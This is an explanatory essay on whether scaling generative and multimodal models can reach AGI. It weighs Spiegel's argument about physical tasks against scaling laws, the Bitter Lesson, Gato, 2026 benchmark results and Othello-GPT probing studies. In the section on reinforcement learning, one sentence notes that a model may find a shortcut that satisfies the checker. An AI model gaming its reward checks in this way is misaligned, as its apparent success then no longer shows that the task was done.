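# Can scaling generative models reach AGI? The argument that joined multimodal networks will fail at physical tasks

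## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that performs at a human level across a broad range of tasks. The companies pursuing it rely mainly on generative models, networks trained to produce data (text, images, video, actions) resembling their training data. They improve these models mostly by scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computation. Many current systems also handle several modalities, or kinds of input and output, such as text, images, sound, touch and movement commands. Researchers disagree about whether this approach will lead to AGI, and part of the disagreement concerns physical tasks.

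On 4 June 2025 the online magazine The Gradient published *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University. He wrote that the attempt to reach AGI by combining modalities in large networks is "sure to fail in the near term". He expects the resulting systems to lack three abilities. The first, sensorimotor reasoning, is working out what to do from what one senses while one's actions change what one senses next. The second, motion planning, is finding a feasible, collision-free movement from a body's present configuration to a goal. The third is social coordination, though most of his examples are physical chores.

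### How the models work

A language model processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion of them.

The basic training task is next-token prediction. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ of some text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the average of

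$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

a quantity that is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that in fact followed. Nobody tells the network what a fridge is. If facts about fridges help with the guess, training tends to store them in some form, and if a cheaper regularity does the same work, training may settle on that. Spiegel regards this indifference as the central fault of the method.

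An encoder is the part of a system that turns an input, such as a photograph, into embeddings. A decoder turns embeddings into an output, such as a sentence, a picture or a series of motor commands. Pre-training is the long first round of training on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on a smaller dataset suited to a particular job. For example, a laboratory can fine-tune a pre-trained model on recordings of one robot arm.

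In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards the actions that brought reward, without a correct answer to copy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning from the consequences of actions. In robotics, the system usually learns a policy, the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. The simplest notation is $a_t = \pi(o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ is the action and $\pi$ is the policy. A network can also learn a policy by imitating recordings of a human operator, so the word does not imply reinforcement learning.

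Two kinds of model combine these parts. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which developers usually build on a VLM, takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements, so it is also a policy. Spiegel criticizes patchwork architectures, in which developers train components separately on different modalities before joining them.

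### Five premises

Spiegel does not number his steps. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. An AGI must be able to solve problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.
2. Many of these problems cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way.
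3. Predicting text gives a network rules about symbols. It does not give a physical world model, one that predicts the next state of an environment from its past states and the actions taken.
4. Joining networks for separate modalities does not repair this, because the parts keep their own training objectives and the concepts they form need not agree.
5. The multimodal route will therefore fail to produce human-level AGI in the near term, and research should start from interaction between a body and its environment.

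Spiegel himself calls premise 3 a conjecture, and the experiments on what language models represent internally bear directly on it. But premises 2 and 3 give little reason to doubt the systems named in his title, because a VLA receives camera images and outputs movements. Its developers can grant that a system using symbols alone will never sweep a floor and reply that theirs also uses images and movements.

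So the argument depends mostly on premise 4, for which Spiegel offers several reasons. One picture fits many captions, and one instruction fits many movements, so a training method that pulls matching items towards a single embedding misdescribes how they relate. Later designs drop that requirement but still leave each decoder to fill in the details, which in his view scatters the meaning of a concept across the system. He also doubts that text, images and actions are the right way to divide up the experience of an agent with a body. And he objects that models copy the concepts people already have without learning to form new ones. He reports no robot trials in support of these arguments about design, and a trial could count against them.

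The second half of premise 5 needs its own support, because the failure of one approach would not show that another succeeds. Spiegel concedes that his alternative, a single perception system and a single action system for everything, would be less efficient. He is also unsure whether it has commercial prospects while narrower models keep solving customers' problems.

### Two older problems

People expected physical tasks to be the hard part long before generative models existed. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that natural selection worked on seeing and walking for millions of years and on abstract reasoning only recently,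 so the older skills feel effortless and people underrate their complexity. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) similarly contrasts GPT-4's results on law examinations, which not every person could pass, with the billions of people who get around and feed themselves every day. The paradox is an observation rather than a law, however, and in 1988 it described programs whose rules people had largely written by hand. A network that learns from examples may still acquire a skill that nobody can spell out in rules, as happened with face recognition. The obstacle for such networks is the supply of examples, and there is far more written text than recorded data on the forces and joint movements of people's hands at work.

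Premises 2 and 3 come from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters and never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought the problem could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the sensory representations a system uses to tell inputs apart and identify them, then combining those symbols to form the rest. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his target was AI that worked by explicit symbolic rules, so the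 objection needs an extra step before it applies to neural networks. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes that step for text, which it treats as ungrounded in the same way. Harnad's solution creates a difficulty for Spiegel, because a VLM does connect the word "chair" with pictures of chairs, which is at least a start on what Harnad asked for. Spiegel has to rely on premise 4 to show that this is the wrong sort of connection.

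### "In the near term"

Spiegel never says how long the near term is, and elsewhere in the essay he drops the time limit. He writes that the multimodal approach "will not bear similar fruit" and that an AGI stitched together from narrow models is "extremely unlikely" to feel complete. A reader could take this to mean that such systems can never do physical work at a human level, or only that they will not do it soon.

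The claims "cannot ever" and "will not soon" need different evidence. "Cannot ever" covers every system of the type, at any size and with any data. No number of failed robots can establish it, because one with more training might succeed. It needs an argument from principle, such as that no data of the permitted kind contains the information the task requires, and one working robot of that type would refute the claim. "Will not soon" depends on how much movement data exists, how quickly laboratories can collect more, and how far error rates fall as they do.

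Spiegel gives one quantitative reason. He says scaling worked for text and images because there were "natural deposits" of both, whereas using the same method to reach AGI would require data from bodies, and nobody has that data. This is a good reason to expect delay, but the shortage could end. His conceptual objections to joint embeddings and scattered meaning, if sound, would hold at any date and make the time limit unnecessary. Spiegel relies on both kinds of argument but doesn't say which one sets the time limit.

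*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that scaling by itself cannot produce AGI, however long it continues. Bakshi proposes twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress against one kind of constraint does not carry over to the others. But Bakshi allows that some of the constraints may be less fundamental than they look, or may be overcome by architectures already under development. This concession makes much of the impossibility claim an empirical question, so Bakshi offers five predictions, each with a condition that would disconfirm it.

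### Which definition of AGI

Premise 1 is the easiest to reject because it is a definition, and other people use different ones. Spiegel holds that a definition without physical problems is not general, but most definitions in use leave them out.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This might seem to include physical work such as plumbing, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. Only the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus clearly includes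 physical work. One of his five proposed tests is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, a variant of the "Coffee Test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Morris and colleagues' own scheme rates systems by performance and generality. "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to many earlier definitions, requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They say the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They observe that physical capabilities seem to lag behind non-physical ones. Someone who shares Spiegel's view could answer that a definition of general intelligence should reflect that lag.

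In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to have the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and score systems with tests adapted from human psychometrics. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57 per cent. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This assumes that manual skill belongs to the body rather than the mind. But one standard list of broad abilities in the psychological theory they build on includes tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. The exclusion is defensible, but it means that a system could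 score 95 per cent on a cognitive scale of this type and still lack motor control, as *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) acknowledges of its own variant.

The choice also affects forecasts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. This standard is demanding for office work, but the forecast does not cover physical tasks such as repairing a car.

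Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the objection that navigation and motor control are robotics and not AGI. They reply that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract planning. They add that even abstract planning depends on bodies, because a route is feasible only if the robot fits under the doorway and the floor bears its weight. This reply gives some reason to doubt a sharp line between mind and actuator. They also predict that most discerning researchers will not believe in an AGI until it has run a robot through long, uncontrolled use. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, avoid the dispute by using a separate term, "Embodied AGI", for systems that perform diverse, open-ended real-world tasks at human proficiency.

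Writers disagree about whether AGI must include physical abilities. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team with three members who also co-wrote "Levels of AGI", list motor control under the generation of actions in their taxonomy of cognitive abilities, but they don't cover touch in detail. The forum post *AGI is Here* concedes that Claude and ChatGPT cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this to the equipment around the models. Spiegel would count the same failure as enough to show that they are not AGI.

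The argument therefore mixes the question of whether scaling generative models leads to general cognitive ability, the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues score, with the question of whether it leads to physical ability. Rising scores on cognitive tests do not refute Spiegel's claim about physical tasks, nor does a robot's failure at such a task refute a forecast about office work.

Performance on physical tasks and performance on cognitive tasks may still depend on each other. Morris and colleagues allow that a system might need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks, in which case failing at physical tasks would also limit its cognitive performance. Cognitive progress could also improve physical performance, since a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard would outperform most robotics engineers at the desk work in their job.

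## What scaling has achieved and what an extrapolation to AGI assumes

The case for scaling began with the finding that larger language models trained on more text made smaller prediction errors. The errors shrank so steadily that a laboratory could estimate the outcome of an expensive training run before paying for it. Whether this trend is evidence that scaling can reach AGI depends on what prediction error measures.

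### A formula for prediction error

Kaplan and colleagues described the regularity in 2020. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

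$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $L$ is the loss, the average of $-\log p$ that training lowers. $E$ is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The $N$ term shrinks as the network grows, and the $D$ term shrinks as the network trains on more text. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

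Take 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of DeepMind's model Chinchilla:

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the last two terms fall to about 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. This halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove, but it takes about a hundred times as much computation, because training computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14 per cent to 16 per cent, and with these constants it can never exceed 18 per cent.

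In the formula, extra parameters shrink only their own term, so they cannot remove the error that comes from too little data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99, including 0.25 from the data term. Chinchilla used the same computation with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

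Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants by refitting the formula to 240 data points recovered from a published figure. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values worse. Their version keeps the form of the formula but puts $E$ at about 1.82, $A$ at 482 and $B$ at 2,085, with exponents of about 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens. It predicts losses of about 1.97 and 1.89 for the same two cases. The corrected fit still supports the main practical advice, to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, but it raises the estimated floor on the loss. The original constants forecast a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, slightly below the 1.82 that the corrected fit treats as the best any predictor could do. The uncertainty on that floor is about 0.03, so the two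 figures don't clearly contradict each other, but a formula can describe existing models well and still mislead about much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted models and the predicted ones widens.

Developers no longer follow the advice exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may train a smaller one on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

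### From lower error to new abilities

Every term in the formula refers to one distribution of text. $E$ is the unpredictability of that text, and $L$ is the error on new samples of it. The formula has no term for how far a task is from the training data, so it cannot predict success on a task outside that data.

Even on ordinary language tests, a model's loss is only loosely related to its performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests on which an earlier team had scored models of increasing scale. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a usable trend. The results also depended on which text was used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training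 corpus looked better than another when the loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on program code.

Some of this irregularity may come from the experiments. One project found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared over a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also say that better measurement methods may overcome the problem. But more elaborate formulas have not yet done so. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks "remains a challenge".

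*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even when their size and architecture differ, provided that the training data stays the same. So a falling loss probably means that a model is becoming more capable, although it doesn't predict which abilities will arrive next. The condition about training data matters for physical tasks because a developer who wants a model to move a robot has to change the data, and the old loss curve then no longer applies.

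An extrapolation to AGI therefore assumes that the curve will continue, that the missing abilities account for some of the remaining error, and that the training data is relevant to every task in the chosen definition of AGI. Results on text prediction support the first assumption fairly well over the range that researchers have tested. The other two are assumptions about intelligence and data, and no value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ can establish them.

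### The Bitter Lesson

Many advocates of scaling rely on the history of AI as well as scaling curves. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Turing Award recipient, draws on seventy years of AI research. He argues that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. General methods that could use more computation then outperformed them.

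Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same change came to Go twenty years later, in programs that combined search with learning from self-play. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it have an advantage that grows over time.

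In The Gradient, Spiegel says it is a misinterpretation to conclude, as some readers have, that developers should build no structure into AI, and he has good examples. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, because its designers assumed that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind current language models, lets each token draw directly on distant ones, because its designers assumed that distant words in a text can be relevant to each other. Both assumptions came from people thinking about the structure of the problem, and they made scaling more productive.

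Sutton's text supports Spiegel's point here. Sutton says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance. He opposes building in the contents of minds, such as simple theories of space, objects or other agents, and wants developers to supply only general methods for discovering such things. Convolution is a borderline case, since it builds in one fact about images and leaves the network to learn the rest.

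Spiegel then uses the essay to criticize the people who cite it. Multimodal models also contain structural assumptions, he says, because their designers choose to treat text and images as separate streams and decide how to join them. This is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't show that such models will fail. On Sutton's account, a system with too much built-in structure does well for a while and then loses to a more general one that uses more computation. Such a loss would discredit the patchwork design, but the more general system could still be a scaled generative model.

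Spiegel's proposal for a single perception system and a single action system is close to what Sutton recommends. But he also suggests that people who keep separate modalities should draw on human intuition and classical fields of study when joining them, which sounds much like the practice Sutton warns about.

The history is also limited to fields where examples were easy to obtain, which is why cheaper computation helped. A chess or Go program can generate as many games as its computers have time to play, and large archives of speech and pictures already existed. Sutton's essay gives no comparable case in which each example required a machine to handle a real object.

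### Gato and "The game is over!"

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a model that seemed to extend the lesson to action. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe training this single transformer on 604 tasks. With one set of parameters, it could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato converts all its data into tokens. It splits text into word fragments and images into small squares, and rounds each joint angle and motor command to one of 1,024 values. It then joins the tokens into one sequence, and the network learned to predict the text and action tokens in it. Most of the action data came from specialist programs that had already mastered one task or family of tasks, so Gato learned largely by imitating experts. It exceeded half the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

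DeepMind's research director Nando de Freitas responded to the result on Twitter with "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" Henney (2022) quotes this in *Scaling False Peaks* to dispute it. In the paper reporting the result, Reed and colleagues more carefully hypothesized that more data, computation and parameters, with an ever wider range of training tasks, could eventually cover any task or body of interest.

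The evidence from Reed and colleagues supports part of this. They compared models with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better for the same amount of training. But that comparison used tasks from the training set. To test new tasks, they withheld four from training, then fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Training on the full mixture gave the best results on two simulated control tasks. On a navigation task, it did no better than training on similar environments alone. On the Atari game Boxing, it didn't help, and a network that started from random values seemed to learn better. They suspect that the game looked too different from the training data.

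The robot test was more encouraging. All of Gato's training data for the arm showed it putting a red block on a blue one. The team recorded 500 demonstrations of a new task, putting a blue block on a green one, with block shapes new to Gato. They then fine-tuned the model on these demonstrations and some simulated examples. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 60 per cent of trials on the real robot, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 trials. Earlier training clearly transferred here, though to a closely related task with the same arm at the same kind of table.

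Henney replied to de Freitas that scaling an approach works up to a point, after which a different organization is needed, much as a large company cannot run on bigger spreadsheets. He also noted how little experience people and animals need to learn something new. His analogy shows that a change of approach is possible, but not how to tell when one is necessary. In 2022 neither man had results that could settle the matter.

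### Results by late 2026

Later results on tasks that don't require a body have favoured de Freitas more than Henney. One example is the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive scale. Another, ARC-AGI-3, is harder for Spiegel to explain, because the ARC Prize Foundation designed this set of puzzle games to prevent success by recall. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the earlier versions measured reasoning about fixed puzzles, while the third requires an agent to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments.

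The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, returns its moves to the game and controls how much of the past it can consult. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives OpenAI's model 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has selected, and its scores are the ones to use when comparing companies. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement featured the model's other score, 99.9 per cent, from a Provider Adapter harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record of past moves.

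OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much such features matter. It describes two changes to the setup for the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its previous reasoning between moves, and the other condensed the record when it grew long. The score tripled with no change to the model's parameters. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A low score can therefore reflect a poor harness as well as a weak model, and engineering outside the network can account for much of a high score.

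In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests, with a score of 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same report says that OpenAI's restricted security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first at the end of November and Fable 5.2 ranked eighth, within the margin of error of several older Claude models. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report, warns that these votes reflect users' preferences rather than ability. None of these results involves controlling a body, but they are strong evidence against a general claim that scaling has stalled.

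### What "scaling" now includes

Kaplan and Hoffmann used "scaling" to mean increasing parameters, tokens and computation. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also includes longer reasoning and more agents. Current systems also search the web, run programs and operate other software. Much of this depends on reinforcement learning after pre-training, which changes what the model learns from.

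In one common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check. It produces a group of $G$ attempts, and attempt $g$ receives a reward $r_g$, for example 1 if correct and 0 if not. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu_r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

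Spiegel's complaint that next-token prediction rewards any easily learned regularity does not fit this stage very well, because a wrong answer earns no reward even if it reads like a textbook. The model may still find a shortcut that satisfies the checker, but it is no longer copying a human solution. However, it starts from what it learned from human text, and the formula shows that training can only reinforce successes the model already achieves occasionally.

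The change helps least with physical tasks. A computer can check thousands of proofs or programs at once, but Wang and colleagues observe that real-world trials take as long as the physical process does, and that nobody can run them freely in parallel. They also expect diminishing returns in general. If loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the total computation, the gain from one more unit is proportional to $C^{-\alpha-1}$ and approaches zero as $C$ grows. They argue for predicting which attempts will be informative and running only those. This could make a limited number of robot trials more informative, but robots would still have to carry them out.

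Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* that a single network trained on very different tasks must settle for a compromise among them, and that a system that sends each task to a specialist can learn from far fewer examples. Their proof assumes a nearly perfect router and a single model that makes no use of the structure in its data. Real networks do use such structure, so the size of the advantage is doubtful. Like Spiegel, Liao and colleagues reject the scaling of a single generative model, but they recommend more division into specialized parts, whereas Spiegel recommends less.

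### Can these models form their own concepts?

Spiegel's objection that models only copy human concepts would apply to mathematics as much as to housework. He argues that people spent hundreds of thousands of years refining their concepts, and models train only on the result. He grants that models can learn within a single session, but says this ability weakens as tasks become more complex and less like the training data.

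ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this. A player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by acting and watching what happens. A score of 62.7 per cent with the common harness is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only replay what they have read. But Spiegel asks for durable concepts, and Astra keeps what it learns about a game in its notes, not in its parameters. People also designed the games, so a model could succeed by recombining familiar ideas about grids, objects and goals. The result counts against the strong claim that such models cannot adapt to novelty, but it leaves open whether they can form a lasting concept that nobody gave them.

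Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test, because they have no known solution to copy. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that every network of points and lines without a bridge (a line whose removal would split a connected piece) contains a collection of loops that together cover each line exactly twice. OpenAI built the model, so its claim should be treated as provisional until independent specialists confirm the proof.

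A correct proof would show that a model can produce mathematical knowledge that its training data did not contain, which would make "copying" a poor description. It would not fully answer Spiegel, because a proof can be new while using only existing concepts. A definition that a model introduced unprompted, and that mathematicians then found worth using in other problems, would be better evidence. But the great majority of human mathematicians would not meet this standard, so failing it would hardly show that a system lacks general intelligence.

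### The sceptics' reasons

Many researchers shared Spiegel's doubts about scaling in 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of the field, with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed at the time, but it predates the results above, and respondents could have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

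Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly said that enlarging language models would not produce human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that, by his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much information through the eyes as the largest language models take from text, and much of that visual information concerns how objects behave. He therefore favours models that learn from video. This comparison supports Spiegel's argument about physical tasks, although the amount of visual data is a poor guide to how much of it is useful.

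LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer after $n$ tokens is $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 0.1 per cent, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. The argument's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are permanent. Models that reason at length often correct themselves, and their success on long problems suggests that the formula does not describe them.

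Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who proposed the cooking test for AGI, argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He said neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and need to be combined with explicit symbolic rules. Progress since then is hard to reconcile with his claim of a wall, at least for work done on a computer. But Marcus can point out that a model that writes and runs a program to get its answer is using explicit symbolic rules, and that few of today's leading systems rely on a neural network alone.

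Sutton's scepticism is awkward for the scaling camp because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" favours methods that make use of more computation. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that they have no goal outside the text, so nothing that happens can show them they were wrong. He granted that they use enormous computation, but pointed out that they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Training with verifiable rewards partly answers his objection, since a model can learn from a failed proof or a crashed program that it was wrong. For a physical task such as cleaning a floor, someone has to build both the robot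 and a way to check whether the floor is clean.

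## Whether predicting text produces a model of the physical world

Premise 3 of Spiegel's argument is that predicting text teaches a network rules about symbols but gives it no model of the physical world. People who disagree cite high benchmark scores, the similar internal representations that separately trained networks develop, and above all an experiment with the board game Othello. Later experiments on taxi routes and planetary orbits seemed to support the premise, but two papers in 2026 challenged that interpretation.

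Part of the disagreement is about the term "world model". Many authors use it for an internal representation of the present state, such as the position of every disc on a board. Spiegel means a model that predicts the next state of the physical world. According to *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), planning requires both a representation of states and a model of how they change.

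### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore alter squares far from the new disc, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token naming one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The network received no rules, picture of the board, or information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorization, the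 team trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to predict whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares. A nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 25 per cent when applied to an untrained network, so the lower error depended on something the trained network had learned.

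A network may contain information that it never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network relies on this representation, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorization can hardly explain that result, because no training game contained such a position.

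A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by training a linear probe to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. It classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer, while a linear probe for black and white never exceeded 75 per cent. Because the players alternate, the pattern that means black on one turn means white on the next, and a linear probe cannot undo the switch because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. Simply adding the "mine" pattern to the activations also changed the predictions as intended, with 0.10 errors on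 average.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) also checked four well-known probing claims by calculating how well simple features of the input predict the same target without the network. A probe that scores no higher than those features is no evidence that the network computed anything. For some of the claims, the input text largely explained the probe results. The Othello claim held up, most strongly with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

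So a network trained only to predict symbols can form and use a representation of something that was never in its input. Spiegel replies in The Gradient that Othello is a special case, because the moves determine the whole board, while there is no reason to think a verbal description determines the whole physical situation. This is a good reason not to treat Othello-GPT as proof about language models. But the objection is about what text contains. It doesn't show that prediction teaches only surface rules, so that claim still can't support premise 3.

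### Rules that fail in some games

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when almost any empty square may be legal. But changing the board representation in 1,000 late positions still changed the predictions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

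In 2024 the forum user jylin04 and three co-authors described these shortcuts in a LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer. Spiegel quotes one from the post: if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. The rule is true immediately after a player takes A4 but becomes false if someone takes B4 later, so the network needs other rules to override it.

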